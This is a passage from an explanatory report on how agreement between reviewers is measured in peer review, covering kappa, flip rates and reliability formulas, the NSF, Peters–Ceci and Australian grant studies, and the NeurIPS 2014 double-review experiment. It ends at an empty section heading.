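# Consistency experiments on peer review of scientific papers and grants

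## How agreement between reviewers is measured

Reviewers often disagree. A consistency experiment measures how much by sending the same paper or grant proposal to two or more separate sets of reviewers and counting how often the sets reach the same verdict. Researchers tried this on US grant proposals around 1980. The best-known cases come from NeurIPS, a large yearly conference on machine learning. Its organisers ran a tenth of the submissions through review twice in 2014 and did so again in 2021. Some recent studies apply the same statistics to AI systems that write reviews.

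The result of a consistency experiment can seem fine or terrible depending on which statistic a reader sees first. Most disputes over these experiments are about which statistic to use, so this report explains the statistics before the experiments.

### From submission to verdict

When an author submits a manuscript to a journal, the editor asks a few people who know the subject, often two or three, whether the journal should publish it, and considers their answers before deciding. In a single-blind system, the reviewers know who wrote the paper but the author does not know who reviewed it. Many journals also hide the author's name from the reviewers. Reviewers often recommend something other than simply accepting or rejecting the paper. According to *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, reviewers at a German medical journal recommended revision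 more often than either rejection or acceptance without changes.

A large conference reviews thousands of papers at once, after a single deadline. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the process for NeurIPS 2021 in detail. Authors submitted 9,122 anonymised papers at the end of May. More than 8,000 reviewers read them and gave each an overall score from 1 ("trivial or wrong") to 10, where 5 means marginally below the acceptance threshold and 6 marginally above it. They also rated their own confidence. By early August nearly every paper had at least three reviews. Authors then had a week to reply, after which the reviewers discussed the paper and could change their scores. An area chair, who read the reviews and led the discussion, recommended rejection or one of three grades of acceptance. The 95 senior area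 chairs tried to keep standards consistent across the 708 area chairs, and four programme chairs made the final decisions. The reviewers, area chair and senior area chair who handle one copy of a paper make up its committee.

Review procedures vary more among grant agencies. At the Austrian Science Fund, at least two experts from abroad comment on each proposal and rate it from 0 to 100, and elected board members present the ratings at a meeting where the board decides (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012, *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*). At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), about three reviewers typically give each proposal a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The NIH sets the weakest proposals aside and sends the rest to a panel, whose members give final scores. For the European Union's Marie Curie grants, experts,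 almost always three, score each proposal separately and then hold a consensus meeting about that proposal alone (*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*).

Nearly all of these schemes begin with independent scores, and most then move to discussion and a decision. Investigators can measure agreement at any of these stages, but the results will differ, partly because reviewers are no longer independent once they have talked to each other.

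### One hundred papers, reviewed twice

Suppose 100 papers go to two committees, A and B. Each committee accepts 25, and 13 papers are on both lists.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 13 | 12 | 25 |
| A rejects | 12 | 63 | 75 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The committees gave the same verdict on 76 of the 100 papers, but B would have rejected 12 of the 25 papers that A accepted. Both figures are correct and come from the same table, so a defender of the process can cite the first and a critic the second.

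Suppose two committees review the same 100 papers and each accepts 25, including 12 that the other rejects. The disagreement rate is the share of all papers that one committee accepts and the other rejects, here 24 out of 100, or 24%. A defender of peer review would cite its complement, the 76% of papers on which the committees agree. A critic would cite the flip rate, the share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejects, here 12 out of 25, or 48%. The 63 papers that both committees rejected are in the denominator of the disagreement rate but not of the flip rate.

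Neither figure means much without a chance baseline, which is the result two committees would produce if they drew lots at the same acceptance rate. In a lottery at 25%, A accepts a paper that B rejects with probability 0.25 × 0.75, and the reverse is equally likely, so the baseline for disagreement is 37.5%. The baseline for the flip rate is 75%, the chance that B's lottery rejects a paper A has accepted. François (2015) shows in *Arbitrariness of peer review* that the flip rate cannot exceed one minus the acceptance rate unless the committees disagree on purpose. The 48% flip rate therefore lies on a scale from 0 to 75%. Comparing it with 100% makes the committees look better than they were, and treating 50% as the chance level makes them look no better than chance.

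The ratio of observed to chance disagreement is 0.64 for both measures (24/37.5 and 48/75) because one is a fixed multiple of the other. If both committees accept the same share *a* of papers and disagree on a share *d* of all papers, the flip rate is always *d*/(2*a*). Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, uses the same identity for one minus the flip rate, which the NeurIPS papers call accept precision. The two rates are easy to confuse, especially near one half. Huang points out that 50.6% is the accept precision in the 2014 experiment and the flip rate in the 2021 one.

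Cohen's kappa packs the comparison with chance into one number. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the largest gain over chance that was possible:

(0.76 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.36

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Values in between give the fraction of the possible improvement over chance that reviewers achieved. Here kappa is 0.36, and the committees agree on only 13.5 more papers per hundred than a lottery would. People often misread kappa. For example, *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) explains a kappa of 0.17 as agreement on 17% more of the manuscripts than chance predicts, which isn't quite what the formula gives.

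François offers a deliberately crude model that reproduces the table. Say 52 of the 100 papers miss some basic standard and every committee rejects them, while each committee independently accepts each of the other 48 with a 52% chance. Each committee then accepts about 25 papers, and the two lists share 48 × 0.52 × 0.52, or 13. In this model, reviewers can recognise bad work but are guessing about the rest. François concludes that a conference should accept every paper that meets the standard, which would reduce arbitrariness to zero in his model. That follows only if the 48 papers really are indistinguishable. The table can't establish this, because a model in which quality varies smoothly and reviewers judge it with some noise gives the same overlap.

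### Whether kappa is too harsh

When one verdict is much more common than the other, chance agreement is high, so even a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. Some researchers reject kappa for this reason. An extreme example comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which pairs of scientists judged whether 568 individual points in human-written reviews were correct and agreed 84.7% of the time. Kappa was 0.12, usually labelled "slight" agreement, while an alternative statistic, Gwet's AC1, was 0.81, or "almost perfect".

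A kappa of 0.12 here implies that chance alone would give about 83% agreement, because the scientists judged most points correct. If the two members of a pair found fault at similar rates, both called the same point wrong only about 2% of the time, and one called it wrong while the other did not about 15% of the time. So they agreed that reviewers are mostly right but hardly agreed at all on where reviewers go wrong.

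The German medical journal study argues that kappa makes journal review look less reliable than it is, and that Gwet's measure or a related one is better. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026), which is about software that picks out relevant studies, reports kappa alongside Gwet's AC1 and PABAK, a version of kappa that depends only on the raw agreement. For the hundred papers above, PABAK is 0.52 and AC1 is 0.62, both well above the kappa of 0.36.

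For accept/reject decisions, though, the objection to kappa seems weak. If a conference has room for only a quarter of its submissions, every committee must reject the rest, and agreement that comes from this quota is not evidence of judgment. Two committees that each accepted 25% of submissions at random would score 0 on kappa, as they should, but 0.25 on PABAK and 0.40 on AC1. It is safer to report the acceptance rate and the raw counts, because readers can calculate the other measures from them.

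### Scores and the number of reviewers

Verdicts throw information away. A paper that one committee just accepts and the other just rejects counts the same as a paper that one loves and the other finds worthless. Scores are finer, and the usual way to treat them is as a sum of two parts: the quality of the paper, plus an error particular to that review. If quality varies across papers with variance V, and the errors have variance E, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is

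V / (V + E)

or the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between papers. Everything else goes into E, including severe reviewers, hurried ones and honest differences of taste. In this simple model the ICC is also the correlation to expect between the scores of two independent reviewers of the same paper, and for that reason it goes by the name of single-reviewer reliability, *r*. A value of 0.3 is realistic and, for grants, perhaps a little generous. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, estimated between 0.18 and 0.29 at four Norwegian funders.

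Nobody decides on one review, however. Averaging *k* reviews leaves V alone and divides E by *k*, and substituting that into the ICC gives the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of the mean:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With *r* = 0.3, the reliability of the mean score is 0.30 for one reviewer, 0.9/1.6 = 0.56 for three and 3/3.7 = 0.81 for ten. The first two extra reviewers add 0.26 and the next seven add about the same again, so a conference gains less from each reviewer it adds. Seven reviewers per paper would reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability and the one that Hesselberg and colleagues use. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) calls 0.61 for the mean of three NIH reviewers "good", following a rule of thumb that starts that label at 0.60. Hesselberg and colleagues would call the same value "moderate", their label for 0.50 to 0.65.

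The formula can also give the reliability of a single reviewer from the correlation between two committees' average scores. Huang does this calculation for NeurIPS 2021 and gets 0.26 if committees had four reviewers and 0.32 if they had three.

These measures assume that reviewers' errors are independent. Reviewers who read each other's comments and move their scores closer together will look more reliable, because their convergence counts as signal about the paper in the formula. Hesselberg and colleagues note that agreement after a panel discussion may come from deference or anchoring, with no gain in information, and that a single consensus score hides whether the members agreed before the discussion. Comparing committees that have no contact with each other avoids this problem.

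### Same judges, different figures

The model of quality plus noise can be used to change only the selectivity of the venue while holding the reviewers fixed. This example uses committees of three with *r* = 0.3, whose average scores correlate at 0.56. It assumes that the scores follow a normal curve and that each committee accepts its top-scoring papers. The figures in brackets are the chance baselines.

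| Acceptance rate | Accepted by both, per 100 papers | Disagreement rate | Flip rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34.5 | 31% (50%) | 31% (50%) | 0.38 |
| 25% | 12.9 | 24% (37.5%) | 48% (75%) | 0.35 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 13% (18%) | 64% (90%) | 0.29 |
| 5% | 1.4 | 7% (9.5%) | 72% (95%) | 0.25 |

The 25% row matches the invented case to within a tenth of a paper, although it involves no coin tosses and no threshold that papers either meet or miss.

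The reviewers are identical in every row of the table, but the measures change with the acceptance rate. As the conference becomes more selective, the disagreement rate falls from 31% to 7%, which could be presented as greater consistency, but the flip rate more than doubles. Kappa falls gradually, because picking out the very best papers from the merely good requires finer discrimination than separating the top half from the bottom half. Comparing the flip rate of a conference that accepts a quarter of its papers with that of a funder that accepts a tenth of its applications therefore doesn't show whose reviewers are better, unless the comparison accounts for the acceptance rate.

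The ICC has a similar weakness. It falls when the sample contains no weak papers, even if reviewers judge the rest as accurately as before. Suppose quality has a variance of 3 and reviewers' errors have a variance of 7, so that *r* = 3/10, or 0.3. If an editor removes the weakest submissions before review, and this cuts the variance in quality to 1, *r* drops to 1/8, or 0.125, although the error variance is still 7.

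Erosheva and colleagues used scores for 2,076 NIH proposals to show how much narrowing the pool can lower measured reliability. Single-reviewer reliability was 0.34 over the full range of submissions, but the standard estimate was exactly zero for any subset smaller than the top 69%. They were responding to a mock review of 25 proposals, all already funded by the NIH, in which the estimate was also zero and which others had cited as proof that grant review is wholly arbitrary. Some of the drop in their analysis is probably an artefact, because they ranked proposals by the same scores they used to compute reliability, which reduces the differences between proposals more than earlier screening by other people would. They also note that with only two or three reviews per proposal, the usual estimation methods can return zero even when the true value is higher. Despite both complications, reliability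 still depends on the papers or proposals being reviewed as well as on the reviewers.

Reviewers can also give similar scores and still have a low ICC. Among the four Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest average gap between a reviewer's score and the application's mean score, about half a point on a seven-point scale, but also the lowest ICC, 0.18. Its scores were bunched together, so there was little difference between reviewers or between applications.

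### Agreeing and being right

All the measures so far assess reliability, which is whether a second set of reviewers would give the same answer. Validity is whether the answer is correct, however correctness is defined for research. Bias here means an error that reviewers share.

If both committees in the hundred-paper case unconsciously preferred long papers so strongly that each accepted the 25 longest, the disagreement rate and flip rate would both be 0% and kappa would be 1. If length had nothing to do with merit, about 6 of those 25 papers would belong among the best 25, the same as in a lottery. No consistency experiment could detect this bias, because both committees share it.

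Poor agreement limits validity because, as *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes, validity presupposes reliability. This limit can be calculated. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, show that if scores are an unbiased but noisy measure of quality, the error rates of a selection depend only on the reliability of the average score and the share selected. For three reviewers with *r* = 0.3 and a 25% acceptance rate, by their method about 16 of every 25 accepted papers truly belong in the top quarter and the other 9 do not. Any error the reviewers share adds to these mistakes, so the calculation gives a minimum error rate.

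Low agreement between reviewers isn't always a fault. An editor may deliberately choose a statistician and a field biologist for the same manuscript. Their scores might barely correlate, since each is judging a different part of the work, yet their two reviews together might be a better guide than two from statisticians who agree. Erosheva and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. It makes a low ICC more ambiguous than a flip rate, because whatever the reason for the reviewers' differences, a flipped paper has lost its place because of who happened to read it.

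Researchers measure reliability because measuring validity directly would require an independent standard of quality, and no accepted one exists for papers or grants. Citations are the usual substitute, but their use is disputed. Adding reviewers makes the average score more reliable but doesn't remove biases that the reviewers share. In the earlier example, suppose that 2 of the 3 units of quality variance are real merit and 1 is a prejudice about the paper's topic that all reviewers share, while the noise stays at 7. Single-reviewer reliability is still 0.3, and every other statistic in this section is unchanged. The average score correlates with merit at 0.61 with three reviewers and 0.74 with ten. With ten thousand, the average would be almost perfectly reproducible, but its correlation with merit would level off at 0.82.

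## The first re-review studies of grants and journal papers, to 2010

In the 1970s the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main government funder of basic research outside medicine, had many grant proposals reviewed by post. A programme director sent each proposal to several outside scientists, who returned written comments and a rating from 10 (poor) to 50 (excellent). The director then decided whether to fund it. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole and the statistician Gary Simon wanted to know how much the outcome depended on which scientists the director happened to choose. They published their findings in *Science* in November 1981 as *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*.

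### Two sets of reviewers for 150 proposals

*Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* (Harnad, 1985) describes and criticises the design of a study by Cole, Cole and Simon. They took 25 funded and 25 rejected proposals from each of three NSF programmes: chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The National Academy of Sciences' Committee on Science and Public Policy (COSPUP) then repeated the postal review with its own reviewers, around four per proposal, the NSF's usual number. COSPUP also collected a third set of reviews from people who did not know who the applicants were, according to *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (Cicchetti, 1991). *Refereeing and Peer Review. Part 4* (Garfield, 1993) quotes Jonathan Cole as saying that removing every clue to authorship left a proposal almost unreadable.

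The NSF made no new decisions from the COSPUP reviews, so the investigators had to define a reversal themselves. According to Harnad, they ranked the 50 proposals in each field by average NSF rating and again by average COSPUP rating. They counted a proposal as reversed if it was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other, which happened to 25% of proposals. Cole, Cole and Simon concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on the proposal and the applicant, and about half on "the luck of the reviewer draw".

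The "half" is relative to chance. Two rounds of coin-tossing that each fund half the proposals would disagree on 50% of them, and a 25% disagreement rate is midway between that and perfect agreement. Newspapers and magazines could easily omit this baseline. The day after the paper came out, Science News' *Luck Is 50% of the Peer Review Process* (1981) applied the estimate for these 150 proposals to peer review in general.

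Harnad thought the conclusions were exaggerated. He pointed out that the three programmes had funded only 36% to 41% of their new proposals in 1975, so a sample with equal numbers of successes and failures did not match what a programme director faced. (The Coles wrote elsewhere that the NSF's true funding rate was close to 50%, but gave no data for it.) Funding decisions also didn't rest on average ratings alone. Directors said that they relied heavily on reviewers' comments, and the economics programme also used a panel, which COSPUP did not replicate. Finally, Harnad argued that counting reversals (proposals that crossed the midpoint) was just a dramatic way of presenting the correlation between the average NSF and COSPUP ratings, which was 0.60 in chemical dynamics, 0.66 in economics and 0.62 in solid-state physics.

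Anyone who knew how much individual reviewers differed could have roughly predicted the reversals without a second review. Cicchetti later calculated the single-reviewer reliability for the same reviews, and got 0.25 to 0.37 for the three NSF sets and 0.32 to 0.36 for the COSPUP reviewers who knew the applicants' names. With those values and the number of reviewers, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts correlations of about 0.64, 0.68 and 0.65 between the two sets of averages, slightly above the ones observed. If scores follow a normal curve, correlations of 0.60 to 0.66 put 27% to 30% of proposals in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other.

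The finding was not necessarily hyperbole, because an applicant cares about the decision, and most readers of a correlation of 0.62 would not guess that it means a quarter of the decisions changing. Harnad also squared the correlations and concluded that 56% to 64% of the variance was "free", which makes luck look larger than the authors' estimate of about half. If a score is quality plus noise, the correlation between two equally noisy averages is already the share of variance that comes from the proposals, without squaring. That gives about 60% proposal and 40% luck, close to the authors' estimate.

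The same data show more disagreement when judged by a fixed cutoff. Cicchetti set the cutoff at a rating of 40, because the NSF had funded 92% of applicants above it and turned down 86% of those below. The two sets of reviewers put 68% of proposals on the same side. His percentages imply that both sets rated 28 proposals high and 74 low, and split on the other 48, or 32%. Part of the gap between this and the 25% found by ranking probably comes from severity, which affects a fixed cutoff but not a ranking. COSPUP's reviewers gave ratings about 7% lower than the NSF's, perhaps because they knew that no money depended on their ratings.

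Neither the Coles' reports nor the *Science* paper found evidence that the NSF's staff picked biased reviewers. According to Garfield, people were more surprised that reviewers in physics agreed no better than reviewers in the social sciences. In Cicchetti's figures, economics has the highest reliabilities.

### Published papers, submitted again

Journals got a cruder test a year later. Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, chose 12 articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments, one from each of 12 well-regarded journals that rejected about 80% of submissions. They replaced the authors and universities with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. (Their magazine summary, Ceci and Peters (1982), in *Peer Review*, gives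 the number of articles as thirteen, and specifies that the journals let referees see authors' names.)

According to the abstract, which Organizations and Markets' *Blind Review Blindly Reviewing itself* (2013) reprinted three decades later, only 3 of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed that they were looking at a published article. Their discoveries stopped three of the submissions, and the other nine went through review. Sixteen of the 18 referees recommended rejection, often for "serious methodological flaws", and the editors rejected eight of the nine.

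Peters and Ceci's design can't establish the obvious interpretation, that referees defer to famous universities and look down on obscure ones. They sent no articles back under the original names, so nobody knows how many of those would also have been rejected. The psychologist Andrew Colman argued that random error explains the result without any prejudice and that this simpler explanation should be preferred. He repeated the argument in his 1991 commentary on Cicchetti.

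Colman's claim depends on how much random error there was. If journals that reject 80% of submissions drew lots, they would reject eight or nine out of nine articles 44% of the time. But referees do better than a lottery. Suppose two referees read each article, with a single-reviewer reliability of 0.3, and the journal accepts the top fifth by average score. An article accepted once would then fail a second review about 59% of the time, and at least eight of nine would fail in only about 6% of such experiments. With a reliability of 0.2, that would happen in about 12%. So random error alone could have produced the result, but such a result would have been unlikely. Nine articles are too few to say much more, and prejudice is only one possible explanation for the extra rejections. Another is that the articles were about two years older at the second review, so their findings may have looked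 less new.

Critics also objected that the study deceived editors and referees who hadn't agreed to take part, and Cicchetti recalls that Peters and Ceci spent about a fifth of their published reply on ethics. Other commentators thought the result confirmed their existing views of journals. In *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, Armstrong (1982) drew on his own review of research on journals to propose an "author's formula" for getting published, which he wrote that Peters and Ceci obviously did not know: avoid important problems, surprising results and simple methods, do not challenge existing beliefs, disclose little, and write unclearly.

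### Whether reviewers agree more about rejection

In a 1991 article, Cicchetti reviewed the evidence on manuscripts, conference abstracts and grants, and found low agreement between reviewers in every field he examined. His best-known claim is that referees agree much more about which work to reject than about which to accept. He took pairs of reviews, sorted each recommendation into "accept" or "reject", and calculated how often the second reviewer agreed when the first recommended acceptance, and how often when the first recommended rejection. For the grants, he compared the two sets of average ratings, using 40 as the cutoff.

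| | Agreement on accepting | Agreement on rejecting | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Abnormal Psychology* (1,319 manuscripts) | 44% (35%) | 70% (65%) | 0.14 |
| A medical specialty journal (866) | 50% (33%) | 76% (67%) | 0.26 |
| *Developmental Review* (72) | 52% (35%) | 74% (65%) | 0.27 |
| *American Psychologist* (159) | 66% (39%) | 78% (61%) | 0.45 |
| NSF and COSPUP grant ratings (150) | 54% (35%) | 76% (65%) | 0.32 |

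The percentages in brackets are chance baselines, which Cicchetti did not put beside his figures. They depend on how often reviewers gave each verdict. If reviewers recommend rejecting 65% of manuscripts, a second reviewer who chose verdicts at random at that rate would agree with 65% of the first reviewer's rejections but only 35% of the acceptances.

Most of the claim that reviewers agree more on bad work than on good disappears once you account for chance agreement. Suppose reviewers accept a share *a* of manuscripts and both accept a share *x*. Their agreement beyond chance on accepting, as a fraction of the largest possible gain, is (*x* − *a*²) / (*a*(1 − *a*)). The expression for rejecting is the same, so with only two possible verdicts, reviewers can never score better at recognising bad work than good work by this measure. For the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology*, agreement was 44%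 on accepting, against 35% expected by chance, and 70% on rejecting, against 65%. Both come to 0.14. Cicchetti's significance tests compared 44% directly with 70%, and random verdicts would also produce a significant difference on that test.

He gave better evidence in his reply to commentators, where he kept the medical journal's six possible recommendations separate and corrected the agreement on each for chance. Outright rejection had the highest corrected agreement, at 0.44. The three grades of acceptance had values between 0.27 and 0.33, resubmission had 0.12, and referral to a more specialised journal had 0.08. This suggests that referees at this journal recognised hopeless manuscripts better than anything else, although the gap is far smaller than the one between 50% and 76%. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* later reported the reverse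 at the German journal, where referees agreed substantially about acceptance but not about rejection.

Cicchetti limited the claim about manuscripts to broad fields such as social psychology or general medicine. In narrow ones such as nuclear physics, he thought reviewers agreed more about acceptance than about rejection. His evidence was indirect, inferred from low rejection rates and from how closely editors followed their referees. Physics journals often asked for a second referee only when a manuscript looked problematic, so the easy cases, on which two referees would have agreed, never produced a pair of reviews to compare.

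His data on editors are more useful for seeing how disagreement between referees affected authors. At the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology* between 1973 and 1978, one editor decided on 1,313 manuscripts that had at least two reviews. He accepted all 17 manuscripts that both referees wanted to accept as they stood. When one referee wanted to accept and the other to reject, he accepted 20 out of 96. An author with one enthusiastic referee therefore depended almost entirely on who the other referee was. Editors also affected the measured reliability by rejecting papers without review. The journal had rejected 333 manuscripts this way, and when Cicchetti counted them as cases where both referees would have recommended rejection, kappa rose from 0.24 to 0.34.

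### Defect or design

By this time most researchers in the debate accepted that agreement was low and argued about whether that was bad. Cicchetti's article appeared with replies from others, two of whom, Charles Kiesler and John Bailar, rejected reliability as a goal. They argued that editors don't pick referees at random. In Kiesler's example, a manuscript might need both a Freudian theorist and a statistician. Bailar went further in *Reliability, fairness, objectivity and other inappropriate goals in peer review*. He thought the purpose of review was to help editors choose what to publish, and that too much agreement meant the editor had picked redundant referees.

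Cicchetti replied that Kiesler had this backwards, because referees drawn at random from a field as broad as psychology would agree even less than real ones do, and choosing people for their relevant expertise ought to raise agreement. He also objected to Bailar's practice as an editor. By Cicchetti's account, Bailar regularly used some referees who never recommended publication and others who never criticised a colleague, and made allowances for them, whereas Cicchetti would have stopped using them.

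Stephen Cole took a different view from all three. His commentary attributed the low reliability to science itself, because competent people at the research frontier of every discipline disagree about what is valuable. On this account, editors and funders have little to fix. Adding reviewers would make the average more stable, but Cole doubted that polling the field more accurately would lead to better decisions, because work that goes against current thinking would do badly. He wanted sociology journals to publish more of what they received, as physics journals did, and he wanted the NSF to admit publicly that many rejected proposals were as good as funded ones and to treat appeals accordingly. Jonathan Cole had made a similar point about the NSF study, telling Garfield that reviewers disagreed "on rational grounds" such as the priority they gave to a subject. Harnad, the study's critic,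 said much the same, so the two sides were closer than the tone of the exchange suggests.

The argument from complementary referees is a good defence of low agreement between two individuals, but a weaker defence of reversed decisions. If an editor or programme director always recruits one theorist and one statistician, two such pairs cover the same ground, and their average ratings should agree more closely than the disagreement within each pair would predict. The NSF study allows a rough test because it compared whole sets of reviewers. Their averages correlated at 0.60 to 0.66, slightly below the 0.64 to 0.68 that the formula predicts for reviewers drawn from a common pool. This shows no sign of deliberate balancing, but with 50 proposals per field, each correlation is uncertain by nearly 0.1, so the test can't rule out a modest amount. If the NSF and COSPUP balanced their reviewers in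 different ways, an applicant's result still depended on which way applied.

Cicchetti thought unreliable review mattered more for grants than for papers. In many areas of social science and medicine, authors usually published a rejected article in a journal of similar standing, but a researcher without a grant might never do the work.

### Two Canadian funders and an Australian one

The NSF study left open whether COSPUP's reviewers, whose ratings had no consequences, behaved like real ones. Hodgson avoided this problem in 1997 by studying proposals that two Canadian funders had both judged. *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, a later analysis of grant panels, describes a study matching Hodgson's, in which 248 proposals went through two similar review processes, and gives a kappa of 0.29. This is close to Cicchetti's 0.32 for the NSF data, so low stakes probably weren't the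 main cause of disagreement in the NSF study. The same paper describes a smaller comparison at the McGill University Health Center Research Institute in Montreal. An 11-member committee assessed 32 proposals, which one committee member and one subject expert also reviewed independently. Agreement between the two processes was poor.

The largest body of early evidence on grants came from Australia, where Upali Jayasinghe, Herbert Marsh and Nigel Bond obtained the records of the Australian Research Council. Each proposal had already gone to several external assessors, so they could estimate the reliability of a single assessor by comparing the existing ratings. In *A multilevel cross-classified modelling approach to peer review of grant proposals*, they used 10,023 ratings of 2,331 proposals to estimate a single-reviewer reliability of 0.21 in the social sciences and humanities and 0.19 in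 the sciences. These estimates were near the bottom of the range of 0.17 to 0.37 found in earlier studies, which had much smaller samples. They also support the Coles' finding that natural scientists agree no better than social scientists.

Averaging several assessors' ratings makes them more reliable, but by less than a funder might hope. In an earlier paper, *Peer review in the funding of research in higher education*, the three researchers reported a reliability of 0.53 for ratings of the applicant, averaged over 4.3 assessors per proposal. By the Spearman-Brown formula, that is equivalent to 0.21 for one assessor. The Council also let applicants nominate some of their own assessors. According to Jayasinghe's thesis, *Peer review in the assessment and funding of research*, these assessors gave higher ratings than the ones the Council chose and agreed with each other less.

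The assessors also rated few proposals each. In the sciences, 4,295 assessors produced 7,153 ratings, fewer than two each. Someone who reads one proposal has nothing to compare it with, and a single low score could be due to a weak proposal or a harsh assessor. The Council therefore tried a "reader system", in which a small number of senior academics each read every proposal in their subdiscipline for a small fee. *A new reader trial approach to peer review in funding research grants* (Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond, 2006) compared this system with ordinary review. Bornmann and colleagues report that the reliability of the average rating of the applicant rose to 0.88, again with 4.3 raters per proposal. That corresponds to about 0.63 for a single reader, three times the value for an ordinary assessor.

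This counts against the view that low agreement reflects an irreducible lack of consensus. If competent people valued different things, letting them read more proposals should not have made such a difference. But the readers were also more expert than ordinary assessors and were paid, so the result doesn't show which of these three changes mattered. The 0.88 is for ratings of the researcher, and senior people in one subdiscipline may agree on who is good because of reputation.

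### Forty-eight studies of journals

In 2010, Bornmann and colleagues pooled published studies to estimate how much journal referees agree. They found 84 studies, dated between 1966 and 2008, and could use 48 of them, which reported 70 reliability coefficients for a total of 19,443 manuscripts. The mean intraclass correlation was 0.34 and the mean kappa was 0.17.

The ICC depends on how the studies are combined. The 0.34 comes from a random-effects model, which assumes that true reliability differs between journals and gives small studies a fair amount of weight. A fixed-effects model, which assumes one true value for all journals and gives large studies most of the weight, produces 0.23. That figure is lower because the larger studies found less agreement. In the meta-analysis, the estimated reliability falls from 0.40 to 0.34 as the number of manuscripts rises from 100 to 500, although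 the published, rounded coefficient would lower it to about 0.30. Cicchetti's journals fit this pattern loosely, with 0.14 for the one with 1,319 manuscripts and 0.45 for one with 159.

Bornmann and colleagues blame publication bias, suggesting that studies finding low agreement need larger samples to get published than studies finding high agreement. They conclude that readers should trust reports of high agreement less than reports of low agreement. This seems plausible, but the correlation between sample size and agreement doesn't prove it. Large samples tend to come from large general journals, and if Cicchetti was right that such journals handle more diffuse material, their referees may really agree less. Bornmann and colleagues can't rule this out, because they tested sample size and discipline in separate models and sorted disciplines into only four broad groups.

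Although the analysis covered 19,443 manuscripts, their other findings rest on comparisons with few coefficients in one group. Studies that described the rating scale reported lower agreement than studies that did not, which the authors treat as a sign that the studies without a description were of poorer quality. Only 4 of the 44 coefficients in that analysis came from those studies. They found no effect of hiding authors' names from referees, but only three coefficients came from journals known to do so. They also found no difference between disciplines, but only seven coefficients came from the natural sciences.

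Another problem is that Bornmann and colleagues squared nine of the 44 coefficients to put them on the same scale as the ICC. These nine were ordinary correlations between two referees' scores, which already equal the ICC in the simple model of quality plus noise. After squaring, a journal whose referees correlated at 0.4 would enter the average as 0.16. This lowers the pooled figures somewhat, though the other 35 coefficients were ICCs and needed no conversion.

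If publication bias is the right explanation, 0.23 is the better estimate for journals, and it is close to the 0.19 and 0.21 found for Australian grants. When a journal uses two referees, the average of their scores has a reliability of 0.51 if a single referee's reliability is 0.34, but only 0.37 if it is 0.23.

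## The NeurIPS 2014 experiment

The early grant studies left some doubt about whether the second set of reviewers behaved like the first, because no funding depended on COSPUP's second reviews and the two Canadian funders ran separate processes. In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the programme chairs of NeurIPS (then called NIPS), avoided both problems by giving the same papers to two halves of one programme committee, under the same rules and deadlines, with real acceptances at stake.

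### Design and results

The conference received 1,678 submissions that year, and the chairs picked 170 of them at random for double review. Lawrence describes the arrangements in *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*, the text of a talk. He and Cortes split the 1,474 reviewers at random, and split the 92 area chairs partly by hand so that each half of the committee had experts in every area. The 170 papers went to both halves, and the rest went to one. Each of the 170 got two sets of reviews, and its authors answered both. The conference accepted any of these papers that either half accepted.

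Four of the 170 papers dropped out before the end because their authors withdrew them or the conference rejected them early. The verdicts on the other 166 were:

| | Committee 2 accepts | Committee 2 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepts | 22 | 21 | 43 |
| Committee 1 rejects | 22 | 101 | 123 |
| Total | 44 | 122 | 166 |

The committees split on 43 papers, which is a disagreement rate of 25.9%, often rounded to 25%. Together they made 87 acceptances, and the other committee rejected the paper in 43 of those cases, so the flip rate was 49%. (Lawrence lists 49.5% as the accept precision, but that is the flip rate.)

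The committees agreed on 74.1% of papers. Two committees accepting papers at random at the same rates would have agreed on 61.3%, so kappa is (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613), or 0.33. In its account of the 2021 repeat, NeurIPS (2021) compares the 25.9% disagreement rate with a chance baseline of 37.5% and reports a 31% improvement. That baseline assumes that each committee accepted exactly a quarter of the papers. With the true acceptance rates, the baseline is 38.7% and the improvement is 33%, which equals kappa.

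The NSF study's 25% disagreement rate is similar to that of NeurIPS, but it indicates more consistent review because the rate expected by chance was higher, at 50%. However, with the fixed cutoff that Cicchetti used on the same grant ratings, kappa was 0.32, nearly identical to the value for NeurIPS.

One flaw in the design was that the area chairs, unlike the reviewers, knew which papers were duplicates. Lawrence and Cortes told them not to give these papers special treatment, but Lawrence acknowledges that some may have done so anyway. The two committees accepted 25.6% of the duplicated papers on average, counting the four that dropped out, against 23.1% for the rest of the conference. Lawrence concluded that a gap this large could easily be due to chance. Leniency would not have much effect on agreement. Extra care would be a bigger problem, because area chairs who knew that another committee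 was judging the same paper may have been more conscientious than usual, and the experiment would then overstate the conference's consistency.

### Whether the result was a surprise

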